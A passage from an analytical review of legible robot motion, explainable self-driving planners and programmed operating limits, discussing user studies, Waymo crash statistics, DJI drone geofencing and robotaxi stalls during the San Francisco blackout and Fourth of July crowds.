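| Destination | 0.08 s before | 9% | 4.62 |

People also sped up and slowed down less abruptly with the three versions that signalled a side than with the other two. The version that signalled the destination ranked last on every measure in the table, although it differed from the version with no signal by a statistically clear margin only in how much of the avoiding the robot did.

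The hallway's geometry explains most of this. A robot heading for the far end can't be mistaken for one heading for the near end, so the efficient path is already legible. Rewarding the robot for showing its destination therefore only holds it to a narrow, direct path, which is often where the person wants to walk. The person needs to know which side to take. One participant complained that the robot with the destination signal "ignored my location".

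Some of the benefit may come from the robot getting out of your way by picking the side you aren't using, rather than from its signal. The fixed-side version helps separate these effects. About half the time, it went against the side that most people favoured, yet people still walked more smoothly than with no signal, so committing early to a side seems to help by itself. But they rated it no more competent than the robot with no signal. Ratings rose only when the robot adapted to people, and Goyal and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of clear signalling and giving way in those versions.

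It is less certain that people *understood* the robot better. The settling time depends on both movements, so a robot that swerves early will raise it even if the person has noticed nothing. Goyal and colleagues also devised this analysis after asking people directly whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, and seeing that the answers did not differ significantly between the five versions. The question's wording may explain this, because "where" suggests the destination, which everybody could see.

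### Walking while distracted

In the second study, 45 new people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three of the versions, and Goyal and colleagues reused the first study's data as the undistracted comparison. The distraction lowered average walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 m/s and raised self-rated mental demand from 4.1 to 8.6 on a 21-point scale.

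Distracted people rated the three versions about the same, but their movements differed. Passing was settled 2.35 seconds ahead with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signal. People also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal. They did so with the adaptive side too, but that difference could be due to chance.

Under the observer model, legible motion should help a distracted person less, as in the fall from 0.92 to 0.65. Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that distraction shrank the benefit. They suggest that distracted walkers respond to motion cues at the edge of their attention without consciously working out the robot's intent. Another possible explanation is that the robot did more of the avoiding, which helps even a person who infers nothing. The robot's share was 24 percent with Social Momentum and 20 percent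 even with no signal, up from 14 percent in the first study. The two groups were different people, and nobody measured their inattention in the model's terms, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

Both studies used a very slow robot and mostly young people from a university. When a robot moves at 0.33 m/s, a walker who notices late still has time to step aside. A delivery robot or a car would leave much less time.

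### Showing which object the robot has guessed

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot steer together. Someone with a motor impairment might push a joystick roughly towards a tissue on a crowded table, while software predicts the target and helps a robot arm reach it. The user can't see the prediction. If a cup stands near the tissue, the arm's efficient motion looks the same for either target, so the user keeps pushing even when the prediction is correct.

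In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the arm's helping motion show which object the software has guessed the user wants. Many times a second, the software scores a range of directions for progress towards that object and for how clearly they point to it. The clarity score compares how probable the movement would be if the user wanted the guessed object with how probable it would be if they wanted the most likely alternative. If the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, the movement barely distinguishes between the objects. If they are 0.20 and 0.05, the movement is four times as probable for the guessed object, and the software favours it even if it is slightly out of the way.

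They first tested 20 people on a screen with two targets almost in line. Halfway through each trial the software paused, and participants said which target they thought it had inferred. With ordinary assistance they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A moderate weight on clarity raised this to 96 percent and a high weight to 99. Participants rated the motion more intuitive with the high weight than with the moderate one (8.35 out of 10, compared with 6.70), but the high weight did not improve how well they felt they had worked with the robot, and some found the robot too assertive. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that exaggeration has a limit.

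Then 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart:

| Measure | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Average joystick effort | 19.96 | 14.50 (27% less) |
| Time per task | 9.91 s | 11.13 s (12% more) |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 5.28 | 8.17 |

The effort figure is an average over time, and the tasks took longer, so total effort per task fell by roughly 18 percent. Liu and colleagues argue that users with motor impairments would gladly accept the extra second in exchange. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report whether any participants had such an impairment. The two ratings were also so closely correlated (0.93) that they may both reflect one general impression.

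### Legible task plans

A robot can also make a whole sequence of actions legible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) gives the example of a scout robot searching a building while a commander follows it on a map. The robot takes a harder route over obstacles because the shorter one would first head towards other rooms. The commander's map doesn't show the obstacles, so the robot has to judge how its route looks on that map rather than on its own map.

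Their model of the observer compares the shortest plan for each goal with the shortest plan that begins with the robot's actions so far. If a room was 10 steps away at the start and reaching it now takes 12 steps in total, it scores 10/12, or 0.83. If another room was also 10 steps away but now takes 20, it scores 0.5, so the observer should favour the first. The software generates up to 200 plans for the true goal and picks the most legible, with an optional penalty for length.

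Across nine standard planning problems, the plans chosen with no penalty scored 54 percent higher for legibility than the shortest plans but were on average about twice as long. A modest penalty cut the gain to 16 percent and the extra length to 36 percent, and a stronger one removed nearly all of both. In a block-stacking problem, the plans grew to about six times the shortest length because loops of otherwise useless actions kept raising the legibility score. A person watching a robot repeat these loops might well find its behavior less clear, but Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans with people.

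### Named concepts in a real car

A car can't easily swerve to show what it might do next, so a team from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional put that information on a screen. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, that the team fitted to an existing learned planner.

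The original planner generates 146 candidate paths, turns each one and its surroundings into a list of numbers, and uses a final layer to score how closely the path resembles human driving. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones. The first converts each path's numbers into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second ranks the paths using only these concept scores. Kenny and colleagues trained the first layer on labelled driving scenes and the second to copy the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 percent.

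This design goes further than the written rationales discussed earlier because the planner must use the concepts to choose a path. In that sense, the explanation is faithful by construction, though it has some gaps.

First, the concept names describe the scores only loosely. On scenes held back from training, only 23 percent of the concepts that the classifier reported were correct, averaged across concepts, though it found 77 percent of those present. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless says that the system identifies concepts accurately. If the last layer can drive as well as before using these scores, they probably carry information that their names don't convey. Kenny and colleagues respond that a badly recognised concept is often the most useful, since it can expose something the planner itself fails to distinguish.

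Second, one of the three road tests described below used a different version, in which the concept layer sits beside the original scoring layer and does not influence the path. The design therefore does not guarantee that this version's explanations are right.

### What the safety drivers did

Kenny and colleagues ran the system on a real car on a private track, with a safety driver who could see the concept scores. They didn't plan the surprises. Three came up during testing:

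| What the car did | What the driver first thought | What the screen showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped short of a passenger pickup zone | It had stopped for the zone | A high score for "close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked cars, and it drove on |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | It had stopped for the cone | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The team took the cone away, and the car stopped in the same place |
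| Stopped for a cyclist | It had recognised the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1 percent | The driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds |

In the first two cases the driver could use the screen to form a new theory and test it on the spot. (The first is the one that used the version without a guarantee, but the car did behave as the explanation implied.)

The cyclist case matters most for safety. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the planner to receive cyclists as an input, so it kept choosing paths that would have hit one. A separate emergency system braked each time, so anyone watching the car would have thought the planner handled cyclists well. The driver noticed the low score only gradually, over repeated tests, and then became more cautious. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, but with so few drivers and no comparison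 group, it's hard to be sure how much of it came from the screen.

The case also shows a limit to what the screen can explain. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can name it. In this case, the car braked but no concept was responsible. CW-Net explains only the planner, and other parts of the car can also act.

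### Larger groups watching recordings

Next, Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Each person picked a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, first without the concept scores and then with them. With the scores, eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others moved towards the correct reason or held it with more confidence. People whose explanation improved also tended to predict better. This was a fairly easy test, because everyone saw the plain recording first and the screen was already known to help with these events.

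A third study had a proper control group. Of 99 people, 51 watched clips from Las Vegas with the concept scores, and 48 watched the same clips with the car's speed and steering instead. After each clip the screen went blank, and both groups answered questions about what the car was perceiving, why it acted as it did, and what it would do if the scene were different.

On surprising clips, the group with concepts did better than the control group on all three measures, by 1.29, 1.00 and 0.61 standard deviations. The largest gain was on what the car was taking in, though people may have read some of that off the screen. The smallest was on prediction, where the average person with concepts beat about 73 percent of the control group, if the scores followed a bell curve.

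For safety, a person drove the car throughout the Las Vegas recordings while CW-Net ran in the background. Kenny and colleagues then picked moments when the human driving resembled the planner's known mistakes, such as braking for no reason. So participants were explaining the behaviour of a planner that wasn't driving, and the concepts did not cause the car's movements in these clips. The study is decent evidence that people can learn to read the display and reason from it. The track tests are better evidence that the display matches what the car does, but there are only three.

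### Understanding the machine and controlling it

As with the robots that researchers had to chase, understanding Liu and colleagues' robot arm doesn't guarantee that the user can stop it. The arm's movement is a weighted mix of two commands:

$$a = \beta\, a_{\text{user}} + (1-\beta)\, a_{\text{robot}}$$

The user's share $\beta$ starts at 0.6 and falls, to a minimum of 0.2, as the software grows more confident in its guess and the arm gets closer to the guessed object. Suppose the software is certain of a wrong guess and the arm is close to that object. Because the motion is clear, the user sees the mistake at once and pushes the joystick the opposite way at the full 5 cm/s. The arm moves at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 cm/s, still towards the wrong object, until the user's resistance lowers the software's confidence. At the starting share of 0.6, the arm would have moved away from the wrong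 object at 1 cm/s. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident wrong guesses and that their method could make these harder to overcome. The outcome depends on the user's share of control, so a designer can fix the problem with a higher minimum or a stop button, without making the motion any clearer.

A supervisor in a car may not have time to read an explanation. In the earlier example of a stopped car 20 metres ahead, only 0.77 seconds were available, less than the one second a supervisor might spend reading a concept score. At half the speed, 5 m/s, the supervisor would have about 3.4 seconds. The safety driver therefore responded well to the cyclist tests. The screen gave the driver a reason to approach the next cyclist more slowly, which left more time to react, although it didn't help the driver brake faster in an emergency.

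None of the CW-Net studies measured how quickly or how well anyone took over. The online participants had no brake pedal and answered questions after the clip had ended. Better prediction should help a driver take over, but a screen also draws the driver's eyes from the road. Liu and colleagues chose to communicate through motion partly because separate displays split a user's attention. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to have people supervise a moving or simulated car, some with the display and some without, and record when they brake and whether they should have. Helping a remote operator who watches several vehicles would be even harder.

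Explanations can also make people trust a machine more than they should. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion helped people work with a robot on a physical task and raised their trust and comfort. Higher trust is welcome when the robot is right, but to detect misplaced trust, experiments must include cases where the robot or its explanation is wrong. Most of these experiments didn't. Kenny and colleagues come closest, because their surprising clips resembled planner mistakes, and people given the concept scores judged those clips better.

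On their unsurprising clips, however, the group with concepts did worse at explaining why the car acted as it did, by 0.51 standard deviations. Kenny and colleagues treat this as no effect because it was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But with groups of this size, the uncorrected 95 percent interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1. The concept scores may have led some people to look for a special reason when the car was driving normally. Most driving is unsurprising, so even a small effect could matter more to a supervisor's judgement over a whole shift than the gain on rare mistakes. A direct test would show people clips in which the named concept is plainly wrong. Given the classifier's precision, such clips shouldn't be hard to find.

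## Operating records: boundaries on place, speed and authority

Most experiments with people finish within an afternoon, but robotaxis, consumer drones and F-16 fighters have operated within programmed boundaries for years. Their records show how often things went wrong with a boundary in place, though they give much less evidence of how much the boundary helped.

### Opening a city to robotaxis

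Waymo starts in a new city by mapping its streets in detail. The cars use the map alongside their cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo says the map also helps it validate the system sooner, so that the service can run without a driver from a rider's first trip. Before each deployment, the company considers both measured results and expert judgement.

The operating domain then grows by area and by road type. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's annual driverless mileage rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. The driverless cars stayed off motorways throughout this period. By July 2026 the service covered 11 US cities, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

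Tesla limited its service partly by speed. The Austin rides that Elluswamy described in 2025, with nobody in the driver's seat, stayed below 40 mph. Four of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the limit was 45 mph, so Waymo's domain already included faster roads by then. A lower cap shortens the stopping distance, but it also keeps cars off many of the roads that connect parts of an American city. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cap made Tesla's service safer than Waymo's, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate.

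### 68 percent fewer crashes

Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The human figures cover all vehicles in the same four urban areas and years, but exclude motorways.

The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even a scratched bumper to the federal government, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the description of every robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

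| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

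The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 percent. We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. Differences in where the driving took place hardly affect the overall result. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco, whereas the human total is weighted towards Los Angeles. Applying each area's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 are 67 percent fewer.

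The result depends much more on how the researchers sorted the incidents. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Counting all of them would raise Waymo's rate to about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, which seems very unlikely. Federal records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents they excluded across all companies. If the same share holds for Waymo and all of those incidents were real crashes, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44 percent below the human rate.

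The counts for particular kinds of crash are small. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62 percent lower to almost four times as high. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles.

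Waymo's injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, but this figure overstates how much better the cars drove, because in 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had no occupants who could be injured.

Teoh and colleagues could not match the roads that the cars used. Waymo's San Francisco domain was roughly the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones (the limit was unknown for another 24 percent). If drivers had 2 crashes per million miles on slow streets and 5 on faster ones, people who did a fifth of their driving on slow streets would average 4.4. An equally skilled fleet that did four-fifths of its driving there would average 2.6, or 41 percent less. But slow city streets could also have more crashes per mile, since they are full of junctions,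 parked cars and pedestrians, and the comparison would then be biased against Waymo. Settling this would take mileage by speed limit, which is not available for either group. Similarly, two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, but nobody knows how far its cars drove in the rain.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't make Waymo as safe as an attentive driver. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale". That is a fair summary, and it applies to the car, its software, its remote helpers and its operating domain taken together. (A crash rate also says nothing about robotaxis that stall and block a street.)

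### How a drone geofence works

A drone with a geofence uses GPS to compare its position with a stored map of zones. According to Fortune (2015), the version made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, warned the user near a restricted area and prevented the drone from entering it.

The zones around airports also limited height. Drones could not take off or fly inside an inner circle. From the edge of that circle, the height limit started at 20 metres and rose outwards at 15 degrees, reaching about 74 metres at a point 200 metres further out. This lets drones fly low near an airport while keeping them clear of descending aircraft. It works only if the map is right, and in Tampa some of the zones around heliports were not centred on the landing pad.

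Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, put a radio receiver on a Tampa roof for 19 days in 2018 and logged 258 detections of DJI drones. The zones had four levels:

| Zone | What the drone did | Detections inside |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Refused to fly unless DJI itself unlocked it | 0 |
| Authorization | Refused until the user unlocked it with a verified account | 2 |
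| Enhanced warning | Refused until the user dismissed a warning in the app | 129 |
| Warning | Showed a message | 227 |

One detection can fall in several zones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way. AVweb reports that a later study at Daytona Beach reached the same conclusion.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Restricted zones are small and cover places where few people would fly anyway, while warning zones cover whole neighbourhoods. If half of Tampa's drone owners live inside an enhanced warning zone, half of the detections would be there even if the warning deterred many flights. A better test would have compared the number of flights just inside each boundary with the number just outside.

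### From no-fly zones to warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into enhanced warning zones based on official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maps. DJI says it introduced the restrictions voluntarily in 2013, when there were few rules for drones. Since then, authorities have published their own zones, and drones have begun broadcasting their identity and position by radio through a system called Remote ID, which makes offenders easier to find. DJI also argues that operators should have control because they are responsible for obeying the rules. According to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, also raised the practical matter of handling requests from authorised users.

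The FAA had never required DJI's geofencing, and it told Popular Science, for *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, that it does not require manufacturers to include the feature. AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, notes that DJI's policy change came ten days after a government notice that opened the way to a ban on its drones, and that DJI flatly denied a political motive. No public document establishes whether the motive was political.

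PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) reports that Welsh also said the same change in Europe a year earlier had shown "no evidence of increased risk". However, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by university researchers funded by the FAA, calls the effect unknown but predicts more incursions near airports, prisons and other protected sites.

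The data so far aren't enough to decide between them. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into a grid and routinely approves flights up to a set height in each square. In data ASSURE's researchers collected before the change, 48 percent of flights in the Daytona Beach grid and 26 percent at Terre Haute, Indiana, went above that height. Some of those pilots may have had separate permission. In the follow-on study, with data up to November 2025, the figure was 58 percent, according to DroneXL (2026).

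The earlier figures show that breaches were already common while DJI's fence was on, which counts against DroneXL's claim that the fence used to prevent these incursions. The increase doesn't show that removing the fence did harm either, because the studies differ in coverage and timing. The second study used sensors at 64 locations, while the earlier percentages come from single airports. The first period in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* also begins in November 2024, two months before the fence was removed.

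Pilots' reports of drones are no more conclusive. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 reports for the first three months of 2026 and 601 for the next three. The increase is mostly seasonal, since the spring of 2025 had 617. There were 1,773 reports from April 2025 to March 2026, close to the 1,762 that Wallace and colleagues give for 2016, when DJI still enforced its zones. The similarity proves little, because the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of report and there were far fewer drones in 2016, but there is no sign of a surge. Many reports are also doubtful. In June 2026, for example, an airline pilot reported hitting a drone near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

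Recorded flight paths would make a better baseline than sighting reports. General Aviation News (2023) describes a study that matched drone and aircraft tracks around Dallas-Fort Worth airport from August 2018 to July 2021. It found 24 cases of a drone within 500 feet of an aircraft in nearly 460,000 drone flights, or about 5 per 100,000. Repeating that count at the same airport with the same method would show whether the rate has changed.

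Single accidents are also hard to attribute. On 8 January 2025 a DJI drone collided with and damaged a firefighting aircraft in California. DJI removed the fence five days later, so the removal can't have caused the collision. The fence itself may have been irrelevant, since AOPA notes that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed clear of the temporary no-fly area.

### Taking over from a fighter pilot

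The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 sets a boundary on the pilot's authority. It is a predictive filter of the kind described earlier, with one fixed escape manoeuvre. Many times a second, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. The autopilot takes over only when the path's clearance above the ground is about to fall below a set margin. It then performs the manoeuvre and hands back control. The pilot can override it at any time.

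The wait is long because of the designers' "do not interfere" rule, and the aircraft loses a lot of height during it. The student who passed out in 2016 was falling at more than 900 feet per second, or at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The system had saved about a dozen pilots, according to public tallies from the early 2020s. These tallies are much better evidence for a limit than any robotaxi or drone record. In a case like the student's, the flight recorder shows a steep dive, an unconscious pilot and a recovery that only the software can have made, so it is fairly clear what would have happened without it. But the tallies don't include needless pull-ups, which are also needed to judge the "do not interfere" rule, or the crashes that the system failed to prevent, which are needed to judge the system as a whole.

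### Isolating the effect of a limit

Robotaxi records contain nothing like the F-16's dives. If a car never enters a motorway, no recording shows the crash it would have had there. Comparing different years doesn't solve the problem. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its driverless mileage more than quadrupled and its service area grew. This doesn't show that widening the boundary made the cars safer, because the software also improved and the mix of cities shifted. With 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the fall could also be chance.

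Data from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, might have allowed a comparison between two systems on similar streets. Cruise operated largely in San Francisco, and 88 percent of its driverless crashes in the IIHS data were on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues found 41 such crashes but could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked comparable mileage data from Cruise.

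To isolate a limit, a company would have to change that limit and nothing else. Waymo could give half of its cars a lower speed cap, chosen at random each day, with the same software, streets and remote staff. For ethical reasons it would be better to tighten a limit at random than to loosen one. The obstacle is that crashes are rare. The distance that each half of the fleet must drive is roughly

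$$n = \frac{7.84\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the crash rates without and with the tighter limit, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the cap halved Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 0.64 per million miles, each half of the fleet would need to drive about 37 million miles. If it cut the rate by a fifth, each half would need about 276 million miles, while Waymo's entire driverless fleet had driven a little over 200 million as of August 2026. To detect modest effects, researchers would have to count a more frequent event, such as hard braking, and show that it predicts crashes.

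The trial should also count the trips that the limit prevents. When a robotaxi service declines a trip, the rider usually still travels, often with a human driver. If the robotaxi would have been safer than that driver on the forbidden road, the boundary increases crashes in the city while improving the company's safety record.

Drone researchers have a natural experiment that they could still use. By DJI's own account, it switched to warnings in the UK, Belgium, Germany, France and some other countries in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the rest of the EU in January 2025. During 2024, then, some countries had enforced zones and others didn't. The effect of removing the fence is the change in the countries that switched minus the change in those that had not yet done so:

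$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{switched}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{not yet}}$$

If close encounters rose from 5 to 8 per 100,000 flights in the first group and from 5 to 6 in the second, the estimated effect would be 2 per 100,000, which is the first group's rise of 3 minus the rise of 1 where the fence stayed on. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not hold, since DJI began with countries whose official drone maps were ready. The comparison is impossible in the United States because DJI changed the whole country at once, and its drones make up more than 96 percent of those that the FAA-funded sensors detect, leaving very few others to compare them with.

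## Incident reports: limits that failed or caused harm

Incident reports cover harm that crash rates leave out, such as a stalled robotaxi delaying an ambulance. A few are detailed enough for readers to trace that harm to a particular programmed limit.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a confirmation request to a remote worker and waited at the junction until someone replied.

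In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave a rough timeline. Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo recalled some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

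Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Without the figure for a normal Saturday, outsiders can't tell how many stops the confirmation requests caused.

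Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA lists at least three such cars, which delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders.

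### From one car to a fleet

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. A simple queue model shows how the same rule could fail in a large outage.

Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute, and 40 arrive on a normal day. The causes are unrelated, such as a double-parked van on one street and a fallen branch on another, so more than 80 almost never arrive in the same minute and every car gets a quick reply. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once. If 120 requests now arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes:

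$$(120 - 80) \times 15 = 600 \text{ requests waiting}, \qquad \frac{600}{80} = 7.5 \text{ minutes' wait for a new one}$$

If requests then fell back to 40 a minute, staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

These figures are invented. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. The real number of requests was probably much smaller, since 7,000 crossings over 11 hours is only about 11 a minute and many crossings needed no confirmation. But the wait depends on how fast requests arrive relative to how fast staff answer them. If 12 requests arrive each minute and staff answer 8, only 60 are waiting after 15 minutes, but a new request still waits 7.5 minutes.

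A car waiting for help at a junction can also create more requests, because it holds up the cars behind it and some of those may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may try to help a boxed-in car before the one blocking it, which achieves nothing. Smith suspects that poor sorting of requests made the delays worse, though he calls this speculation. He adds that if the outage had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have received any remote help.

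Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right in that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the design had them wait in a live traffic lane, so a slow reply left the street blocked. Partly because of stops like these, Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of an acceptable fallback needs a minimum standard.

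Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions more decisively. Another new tool alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. In the illustrative queue, cutting requests from 120 to 60 a minute would clear the backlog. Hiring enough staff for the peak would also clear it, but two-thirds of them would be idle on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

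The remedy also removes a human check. The size of that loss depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait, and neither of Waymo's accounts includes that number. Staff can also be wrong, as in a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 described by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A driverless car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The confirmation limit worked as designed, but the car would have done better to stay stopped.

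### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that robotaxis had trouble with the crowds despite advance planning and a geofence meant to manage traffic. Several stalled in traffic lanes, and some ran out of battery power. The jam trapped shuttle buses and the tow trucks sent for the stalled cars, so some removals took three to four hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show.

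Waymo said its robotaxis stalled because of severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some of the cars drove off once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery as they idled.

How much Waymo's cars contributed to the San Francisco traffic jam on July 4th is less clear than in December. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes a line of stalled Waymos that blocked a key connecting road, and an email in which Uber blamed Waymo. Uber competes with Waymo, and its main figure, that 66 percent of its drivers in the area were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm, measures the jam but doesn't show what caused it. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled cars one part of a "stew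 of bad things". The cars were probably both caught in the jam and making it worse.

The flat batteries show a weakness in using stopping as a fallback. Safety proofs usually assume that a machine can stay stopped indefinitely. But a stationary electric car with its computers running drains its battery, and after some hours it can no longer move out of the way, even if someone tells it to. A limit on waiting time, or a rule that sends a car home while it still has enough charge, would reduce that risk, but some trips would be lost.

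Four days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, sent an open letter to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) wrote that it had found a "clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other first responders over the past several months. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter gives no dates or counts, and it doesn't mention the fireworks. It also names no company and sets no performance standard, according to a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, published by Mondaq (2026). The letter is therefore better evidence of the agency's concern than of how common the problem is.

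The letter describes cars that stop and block ambulances, and cars that drive into fire scenes. These are opposite errors, so making cars more decisive, as Waymo did after the power cut, helps with blocked ambulances but could lead more cars into fire scenes.

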